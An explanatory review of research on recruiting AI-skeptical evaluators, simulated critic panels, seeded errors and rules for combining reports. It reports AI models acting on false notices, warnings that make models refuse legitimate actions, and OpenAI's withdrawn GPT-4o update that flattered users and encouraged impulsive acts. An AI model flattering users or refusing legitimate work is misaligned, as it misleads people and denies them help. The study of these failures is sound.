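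*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether warnings make models discerning or just suspicious. Three models rated the credibility of AI-generated stories and information from public agencies after receiving one of several messages, such as a warning about misinformation, examples of it, or unrelated text. Most messages changed the models' general readiness to believe things more than their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart. In one model, an unrelated message changed this readiness about as much as examples of misinformation did, and neither noticeably improved the model's ability to tell the texts apart.

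The exceptions included a plain instruction to be skeptical, which raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.094 on GPT-OSS-20B, from 0.726, and a simple warning, which raised it by 0.061 on Gemma-2-27B. But the generated stories were mostly true or impossible to verify. People checked 150 of them and found none that was demonstrably false, so a model that accepted them as true was not necessarily wrong.

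Another part of the study used 196 notices that were definitely false, each paired with a legitimate one. The notices asked for passwords or payments, or gave practical information such as a new location. A user then asked the model to act on the notice. A simple warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of five models, by 8 to 21 percentage points relative to an unrelated message of similar length. The warning also prevented some legitimate actions, and the table shows two models for which this effect was large. A hit is a failure to act on a false notice, and a false alarm is a failure to act correctly on a legitimate one.

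| Model | Warning | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | No | 71% | 11% | 1.78 | 0.34 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Yes | 93% | 52% | 1.43 | −0.76 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | 25% | 4% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | 47% | 22% | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Both models prevented more harm after the warning, but by these calculations they became less selective in what they refused. Yet the same warning made all five models' credibility ratings better at separating false notices from legitimate ones, so a simulated evaluator's ratings may be a poor guide to how it will act. Four of the five models were fairly small open ones, and stronger models may respond differently.

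The models carried out harmful actions 15 percentage points more often on average when they did not have to rate a notice's credibility first. A form that requires a credibility rating for every output might also prompt people to check more carefully, but this experiment tested only models.

### A panel of simulated evaluators

Simulated evaluators can also search for faults themselves. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na had AI agents converse with a chatbot as 32 personas with different jobs, ages, regions, personalities and levels of expertise. Each persona carried out 15 tasks in fields such as healthcare and software, scored the chatbot and recorded its strengths and faults in a diary. Jung and Na repeated this with a second pair of models, for a total of 960 conversations. Both work for MPhora, a company in this field.

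As the panel grew, its scores became reliable faster than it ran out of new findings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the average score was 0.29 for one agent, 0.77 for eight and 0.93 for 32. After merging similar comments, Jung and Na found that the number of distinct findings grew roughly as:

findings = 7.8 × N^0.69

where N is the number of agents. Doubling the panel therefore produced about 61% more findings. Eight agents had reached 82% of the reliability of the full panel, but only 42% of its findings.

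The number of findings kept growing even without a variety of personas. Jung and Na repeated the experiment with 32 identical agents that had no persona, and the exponent was 0.67 instead of 0.69. At that rate, doubling the panel still produces about 59% more findings. Repeated runs of the same model can produce different findings because its conversations vary.

Detailed personas seemed to produce more observations per conversation. In a smaller test on three tasks, agents with a detailed persona recorded 13.2 per conversation, compared with 9.0 for those with a simple persona and 8.6 for those with none. But repeating one agent eight times produced 12.8, nearly as many as a varied group. The small difference between a simple persona and none suggests that briefly telling a model who it is may add little. All these figures may count the same observation several times, so they don't measure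 how many different faults each group found.

Expertise made a larger difference. The eight expert personas reported problems in 114 categories, compared with 60 for the seven novices. One expert gave the chatbot technical details about a software failure, which made a superficial answer easier to expose than when a novice described the same problem in general terms. Another model, which had no information about the personas, also gave the experts' conversations slightly lower scores, so the experts were probably asking harder questions and not just grading more strictly.

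An expert persona still depends on what the underlying model knows. When Jung and Na used a weaker model to play the personas on three tasks, the difference between the experts' and novices' scores almost disappeared. Instructions to people have a similar limit, since a role can encourage someone to use knowledge they have but cannot supply what they lack.

None of the personas particularly distrusted AI. The closest trait was low agreeableness, and more agreeable agents gained trust in the chatbot more readily (a correlation of 0.75). However, the researchers had programmed each agent's emotions to depend partly on its personality, so the correlation mainly confirms that the program worked. It does not show that less agreeable agents found more real faults.

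Nobody independently checked whether the findings were true, so some of the growth could come from false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 30 real faults, each agent has a 10% chance of finding each one, and each agent also invents a different false complaint. Doubling the panel from 16 to 32 agents would add about 21 findings, but fewer than five would be real. Counting all of them would make the larger panel look much more useful than it was.

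Jung and Na also compared the agents with 43 people who had used the same chatbot. The agents' scores differed from people's by about as much as people's differed from one another. After reading the agents' diaries, 41% of participants said the agents had found issues that they themselves had missed, and 19% said the reverse. This suggests that simulated evaluators can add to what people find. But people may accept a plausible complaint once they read it, and the researchers did not recruit participants for skepticism.

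### Comparing the substitutes with recruited skeptics

The substitutes seem to reproduce different parts of what a skeptic might contribute. Instructions can lower a person's threshold for flagging problems and, on easy material, help them use their own judgment. An assigned devil's advocate ensures that a group hears objections, though listeners may take them less seriously than a real skeptic's. Simulated critics can generate many questions and list possible faults for people to check. None of these has been shown to reproduce a skeptic's reasons for looking in a particular place, such as a bad experience with an earlier system.

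For a fair comparison, a researcher would again measure people's trust in AI well before the task. The researcher would then tell a random half of the skeptics and a random half of the comfortable evaluators to be skeptical, and repeat the instruction throughout the task. Everyone would check the same outputs, some with deliberately planted errors. If instructed comfortable evaluators matched uninstructed skeptics on both hits and false alarms, there would be little reason to recruit skeptics for that kind of checking.

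To compare how people search, the researcher would let both groups question the system freely. A third group, made up of comfortable evaluators, would each be assigned to write a case against the system, and a panel of simulated critics would test it too. Judges who did not know where each report came from would decide which faults were real. The most informative result would be how many of the skeptics' confirmed faults each substitute also found.

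The budget should include the cost of checking those finds. The 960 simulated conversations cost $229, or about 24 cents each. At $15 an hour, having someone spend two minutes checking each of 13 observations from one conversation would cost about $6.50, or 27 times as much as the conversation. Merging duplicates would reduce the cost, but a simulated skeptic that raises many false alarms could still cost more than a discerning person.

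## How should skeptics be recruited and their findings combined?

A developer can identify skeptics with a short questionnaire, but the scores reflect people's general feelings about AI more than how well they check its work. Planting errors for them to find is a better test of that skill. How the developer combines their reports may matter as much as whom it recruits, because a majority vote discards nearly everything that only one skeptic notices.

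### What the questionnaires measure

*The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) tested the GAAIS, a 20-statement questionnaire, on two samples of about 300 British adults. People rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Twelve statements are positive, for example that AI is exciting, and eight are negative, for example that AI is sinister or that organizations use it unethically. The two sets are scored separately. The scores correlated at only 0.40 and 0.48, so a person can easily be both excited and worried about AI.

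Only one statement, "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors", is directly about accuracy, and it was the most weakly related to the other negative statements. The attitude the negative statements share explained 10% of the variation in answers to it in one sample and 13% in the other, compared with 72% and 64% for the statement that AI is sinister. A very unfavorable score therefore mostly identifies people who find AI menacing, who may or may not expect it to make errors.

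*Attitudes Towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) presents the ATTARI-12, which combines 12 statements about beliefs, feelings and intended behavior into a single score. This makes it easy to rank applicants, but someone with strong mixed feelings can get the same middling score as someone who is indifferent. Krägeloh and colleagues developed a third questionnaire with 604 Americans in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* (2025) and found that positive and negative attitudes were distinct rather than opposite ends of one scale. They also object that some GAAIS statements, such as one about shivering with discomfort at future uses of AI, may express anxiety rather than an attitude.

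None of these questionnaires was designed to find good evaluators. A recruiter who wants people who will catch wrong answers could add a direct question, such as how many of a chatbot's next 100 answers the applicant expects to be wrong.

Applicants should answer the skepticism questions well before the task, so that the task can't affect their answers. Beck and colleagues left a week between the two, and a longer gap also seems workable. When Stein and colleagues retested 150 German students after about a month, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. At that correlation, about two-thirds of the people in the most skeptical quarter would still be in that quarter a month later. Evaluators who spend that month testing an AI system might change their minds more than the students did.

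### What else the scores select for

People who dislike AI also tend to differ from others in age, trust and personality. The table shows standardized regression coefficients from Stein and colleagues' survey of 298 Americans and from the second British sample. In every column, a positive number means that people with more of the trait viewed AI more favorably.

| Trait | ATTARI-12 | GAAIS, positive statements | GAAIS, negative statements |
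|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | not significant | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | not significant | not significant | 0.18 |
| Extraversion | not significant | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| Neuroticism | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Belief in conspiracies | −0.22 | not measured | not measured |
| Distrust of corporations | not measured | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| Computer expertise | not measured | 0.17 | 0.15 |
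| Age | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.14 |

Some of these side effects could be useful. Someone who distrusts corporations may look for faults that a developer would prefer to ignore. Other side effects are unwelcome, because evaluators need to be careful and understand something about computers, and a person who sees conspiracies everywhere may mistake an ordinary bug for deliberate wrongdoing.

The differences are modest, though. If the coefficients are close to the simple correlations, the most skeptical quarter of applicants on the ATTARI-12 would score only about 0.3 standard deviations above the average applicant on belief in conspiracies and about 0.4 below on agreeableness. Age, sex and all the personality traits together explained 14% of the variation in ATTARI-12 scores, so skeptics are a varied group.

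Recruiters also need to remove careless answers. Stein and colleagues excluded 55 of their 353 participants, most of them for finishing in under three minutes. Someone who ticks the same box throughout the ATTARI-12 gets a neutral score, because half of the statements are favorable and half unfavorable. But ticking "strongly agree" throughout the GAAIS gives the most unfavorable score on the negative statements, so a careless applicant could look like an extreme skeptic.

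### Quotas

Quotas can keep a panel of skeptics from filling up with older people who know little about computers. The recruiter would first group applicants by expertise and age, then choose the most skeptical people within each group.

Recruiters can set quotas on attitude to keep the extremes from dominating. A panel of ten might include three people from the most skeptical quarter, three from the most favorable quarter and four from the middle, with at most one person from the most extreme 5% at either end. These numbers are only an illustration, since no study has tested which mix finds the most problems. The cap is useful because a person who rejects all AI on principle may flag everything, which gives the developer no information. But people with extreme attitudes don't necessarily have poor judgment, so a recruiter could waive the cap for applicants who are good at finding planted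 errors.

Limiting the number of reports or attempts per person would keep a few very active members from undoing the quotas.

### Planting errors

Good seeded errors take a lot of work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of right and wrong answers to difficult questions. For 198 science questions, a language model drafted a wrong solution, and experts tried to make the mistake subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. The experts changed 165 of the drafts. They also aimed for a clear first error in each solution, which lets a researcher check whether an evaluator found the real mistake or just guessed that there was one. For programming problems, Recchia and colleagues kept a planted bug only if tests confirmed that it broke the program.

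Someone also has to check the material that is supposed to be sound. Programmers reviewed 648 AI-written explanations that had reached the right verdict on whether a program worked, and found problems in 323 of them. A researcher who assumed that all 648 were sound would have counted those 323 findings as false alarms. This kind of mistake would most lower the measured performance of discerning skeptics.

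Even experts often disagree about what is flawed. In 452 AI-written arguments, two or three experts marked each sentence that seemed illogical, untrue or misleading, nearly always without seeing one another's judgments. The table shows how often only one of them objected.

| Subject | Sentences that at least one expert flagged | Share that only one expert flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 149 | 30% |
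| Evidence law | 150 | 39% |
| Lojban | 1,410 | 22% |
| Surgery | 1,077 | 44% |

Recchia and colleagues label these sentences "ambiguous". A test of evaluators should leave them out, because nobody can say whether flagging one is a hit or a false alarm. In a real evaluation, however, some lone flags will mark faults that the other experts missed, so a developer can't ignore lone flags.

Everyone taking the test should receive the same information about how common the errors are. Partway through one medical data collection, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20% of the questions. The clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the answer key 58% of the time, up from 46%. Agreement rates hardly changed among the nine clinicians who shared the second review. The later questions may have been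 easier, so the information may not have caused the change.

A test of reasonable length can identify poor evaluators but can't rank similar ones. For someone with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is nearly twice the 0.13 difference between the less and more favorable halves in the emissions study.

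### Checking reports without knowing who filed them

Once evaluators have filed their reports, other people need to decide which problems are real. These reviewers should not know who filed each report, since they might dismiss one from someone known for complaining. The developer can remove names, put every report into the same format and mix the skeptics' reports with everyone else's.

Two reviewers could then check each report separately. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which compares an AI judge with human experts, counts an error only if two people flag it without seeing each other's labels. Requiring agreement makes sense when both reviewers are looking at the same reported fault and the evidence for it, but it is a poor way to discover faults. If a skeptic notices a problem 60% of the time and a comfortable colleague independently notices it 10% of the time, both will notice it only 6% of the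 time.

Two reviewers who are both comfortable with AI might agree that flattery is good service, so the developer should choose reviewers with different attitudes and give them a written standard. It should also keep the reports they disagree about. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends retaining information about evaluators along with their judgments, so that systematic disagreement stays visible. To keep the review blind, the developer can store attitude scores separately and link them to the reports afterward.

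### When only one evaluator flags a problem

The developer must decide how many evaluators need to flag an output before anyone reviews it. Suppose a chatbot has a rare problem, and one skeptic and four comfortable evaluators judge its outputs independently. The skeptic has a 60% chance of flagging an output with the problem and a 15% chance of flagging a sound one. For each comfortable evaluator, the chances are 10% and 5%.

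A majority vote needs at least three flags. The chance that two or more of the comfortable evaluators flag the problem is 0.0523, and the chance that three or more do is 0.0037. The panel therefore catches it with probability:

0.6 × 0.0523 + 0.4 × 0.0037 ≈ 0.03

If any flag is enough to trigger a review, the panel misses the problem only when all five people miss it, so the probability of catching it is:

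1 − 0.4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.74

The table compares this panel with five comfortable evaluators under three rules.

| Flags needed for review | Problem caught, with skeptic | Problem caught, without | Sound outputs reviewed, with skeptic | Sound outputs reviewed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Two | 23% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| One | 74% | 41% | 31% | 23% |

Recruiting the skeptic has almost no benefit under a majority vote. When one flag is enough, the skeptic raises the share of problems caught by 33 percentage points but also sends another 8% of sound outputs to review. If 10 of 1,000 outputs have the problem, the panel catches about three more of them and sends about 81 more sound outputs to review, or about 25 for each extra catch. If only one output in 1,000 has it, the number rises to about 250 for each extra catch.

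The skeptic working alone would catch 60% of the problems and send only 15% of sound outputs to review, which is better on both counts than five comfortable evaluators. Here too, a developer could use a more efficient rule than reviewing every flag, such as reviewing everything the skeptic flags plus anything that at least two of the others flag. This would catch 62% of the problems and send 16% of sound outputs to review. But the developer would need to know beforehand that the skeptic is better at this kind of problem. The developer could test this with seeded errors, which might also show that comfortable evaluators are better at another kind.

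The assumption of independence may be badly wrong. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), correlated errors can leave a panel of nine AI judges with the equivalent of about two votes. If the comfortable evaluators always flagged the same outputs, five of them would catch the rare problem only 10% of the time. Replacing one with the skeptic would raise this to 64%. Shared blind spots among the comfortable evaluators therefore make a skeptic more valuable, as long as the skeptic doesn't share them too.

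### Choosing whose judgments count

Where people disagree about what counts as a problem, the developer must also decide whose judgment matters. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make this choice explicit in *Jury Learning*. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each with five toxicity ratings from 0 to 4 drawn from a pool of 17,280 people, to predict how each person would rate a new comment. A developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings in each and takes the median of those averages. The comment counts as toxic if the result is 1 or more.

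Averaging can give a minority with strong views more influence than a majority vote does. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and the other nine rate it 0, the average is 1, which is enough for the comment to count as toxic. If only one juror rates it 4, the average is 0.33, so a lone skeptic still wouldn't change the result.

Gordon and colleagues asked online community moderators to design juries and analyzed 16 of the resulting designs. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments the original raters had disagreed about. The comments had no independently established right answers, so it is unclear whether the new verdicts were better. The jury system also used a different model from the standard classifier, so some verdicts might have changed even with an ordinary jury.

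The experiment also supports choosing individuals rather than groups. The standard classifier's predictions of a person's rating were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the person's demographic and other group characteristics reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their own past ratings as well reduced it to 0.61.

The data did not include raters' trust in AI, so a developer who wanted skeptical jurors would first have to give raters an attitude questionnaire. The developer could then reserve more seats for uneasy evaluators when a chatbot claims to have feelings, much as Gordon and colleagues suggest adding women to juries that judge misogynistic comments. Their system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one comfortable juror with a skeptic would reverse it, a person should probably review the case.

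Jury learning only helps judge material that someone has already collected. A simulated juror can predict how a skeptic would rate a conversation, but it doesn't generate new questions to ask the chatbot.

### The release of GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

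The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favor agreeable replies. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

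Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as math and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The company then gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

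Most automated results looked good, and users seemed to like the model. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly report it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague misgivings against the favorable results, and it released the update.

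The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says releasing the update was "the wrong call". It promised to consider blocking a release over behavior or personality problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an early trial for users who volunteer. Those volunteers could well be people who already like ChatGPT, in which case they would have trouble noticing that it was flattering them.

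The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user comparisons overrule the vibe checks. The AI newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, noting that a developer has hundreds of signals to consider and that testers can struggle to say what is wrong with a strange model, so relying on their impressions feels risky.

The episode shows that testers' unease can point to a real fault that other tests miss, but not how often such unease is right, because OpenAI does not say how many earlier versions also felt slightly off and turned out to be fine. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad releases and 30% of good ones, and one release in ten is bad. Their unease would then be right only 23% of the time. That is enough to justify a short delay for more tests, though perhaps not to cancel a release. A developer could ask the testers which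 replies bothered them and check whether those replies had something in common, such as praise for bad ideas.

The episode is also weak evidence for recruiting uneasy people. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who know the company's standards well, but it did not report their attitudes toward AI. Those who felt uneasy may have been more skeptical than their colleagues, or just more familiar with how the model normally behaved. Either way, the existing testers had already given a warning, and the company lacked a procedure for following it up.

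### The case for dispassionate experts

Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* describes nearly the opposite policy. The company, which evaluates how AI systems handle politics and breaking news, looks for experts who can set their own views aside and present opposing arguments fairly, as a judge would. It wants a representative group but warns that aiming for a perfect balance of viewpoints can make it harder to find independent thinkers. The experts work under their own names because the company believes people with a reputation to protect are harder to pressure.

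This policy has clear advantages for judging answers on contested topics. Most crowd workers don't know enough to tell whether a summary of Iran's nuclear negotiations is fair, and disliking AI would not help them. A skeptic with strong political views might also mark every answer that favors the other side as faulty.

The argument is less convincing when the goal is to discover problems. Someone who reasons calmly about an answer may never think of the question that would expose a failure. Experts with public reputations may also hesitate to report a vague suspicion in case it is wrong. Forum AI does not explain how it measures dispassion or present data showing that its experts find more faults, and it has a commercial interest in the policy.

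A developer could have skeptics and uneasy evaluators search for problems, then have dispassionate experts decide which of the reports are right. Forum AI favors combining different kinds of expert, such as former officials and investigative journalists, because each may notice distortions that the others miss.

### Stacked panels and feigned skepticism

If a developer recruits skeptics, critics could accuse it of stacking the panel against its own system or a competitor's. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could similarly misuse jury learning by deliberately choosing racist jurors. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting people object to it. They compare such an objection to a *Batson challenge*, in which a party in a US court argues that the other side has removed jurors on impermissible grounds.

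Choosing skeptics as evaluators invites an accusation of bias, which is most serious when the panel produces a score. If people chosen for their distrust give a chatbot three out of ten, the score reflects who was chosen as well as the chatbot's quality. The accusation matters much less for a specific fault that anyone can reproduce. A developer should therefore use skeptics to find faults and a more representative group to produce average ratings. Relying on whoever volunteers can also bias the results, because volunteers may be unusually comfortable with AI.

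Applicants may also feign skepticism. Scores on the ATTARI-12 had almost no correlation (0.04) with a tendency to give socially desirable answers, but the people in that study had nothing to gain from saying they disliked AI. Recruiters could tell applicants that their answers may affect selection without saying which answers they prefer, and place the questions about AI in a longer survey. They could also use planted errors to identify anyone who tries to look skeptical by flagging everything. Someone who feigns skepticism but catches many errors with few false alarms would still be worth hiring, although they may not search where a real skeptic would.

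### The strain on anxious people

Recruiting skeptics does not seem to mean recruiting anxious people. Neither Stein and colleagues nor Schepman and Rodway found a significant link between neuroticism and attitudes toward AI, and Krägeloh and colleagues found only weak links with depression, anxiety and stress.

Recruiting uneasy evaluators is riskier than recruiting skeptical ones, because the work may consist of the kind of conversations that upset them. A recruiter can reduce the risk by selecting for discomfort with humanlike machines rather than for general anxiety. Evaluators could read transcripts in short sessions and stop at any time without losing pay. The developer should also protect their answers, because a leaked list of employees' fears and suspicions could embarrass those employees.

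### A randomized comparison of panels

Researchers can randomly assign recruitment rules to panels, even though they can't randomly make people skeptical. This would measure what a developer gains from recruiting skeptics, regardless of whether the gain comes from their distrust or from something that tends to accompany it, such as carefulness.

Everyone in a large pool would complete an attitude questionnaire and a short test with planted errors, at least a week before the main task. The researcher would then form three kinds of panel:

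| Panel | Members |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Five people chosen at random from the pool |
| With a skeptic | Four people chosen at random and one from the most skeptical quarter |
| With a high scorer | Four people chosen at random and one from the quarter with the highest d′ on the test |

Some panels would include a high scorer on a skill test, because a developer could skip the attitude questionnaire if the skill test worked just as well. All panels would have the same mix of expertise, and all members would receive the same instructions, pay and time.

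Each person would work alone. In the first half of the task, they would check a fixed set of outputs, about 5% of which would contain planted errors. In the second half, they would question a chatbot however they liked. The researcher would have planted 40 faults in this chatbot, some obvious and others subtle, including flattery and false claims of feeling. Reviewers would confirm or reject each report without knowing which panel it came from. They would also look for faults that nobody had planted.

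The main result would be the share of the 40 faults that each panel found. The researcher would also count confirmed faults per hour of work, including the reviewers' hours, so that false alarms would lower a skeptic's score. Because the panel members worked separately, the researcher could combine the same reports under different rules and see how many faults a majority vote would have discarded.

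If the share of problems found varies between panels with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 63 panels of each kind, or 945 people in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. If, say, only 40% of those who answer the questionnaire went on to do the task, the pool would need about 2,800 people to supply enough skeptics and high scorers. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take nearly 400 panels of each kind.

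If the panels with a skeptic beat the ordinary ones only on the fixed outputs, the skeptics were probably better at checking but not at searching. If they did better only with the chatbot, that would suggest they asked different questions, which the reviewers could confirm by reading the conversations. If the panels with a high scorer found as many faults as the panels with a skeptic, and mostly the same ones, the developer could drop the questionnaire and recruit by test results alone.
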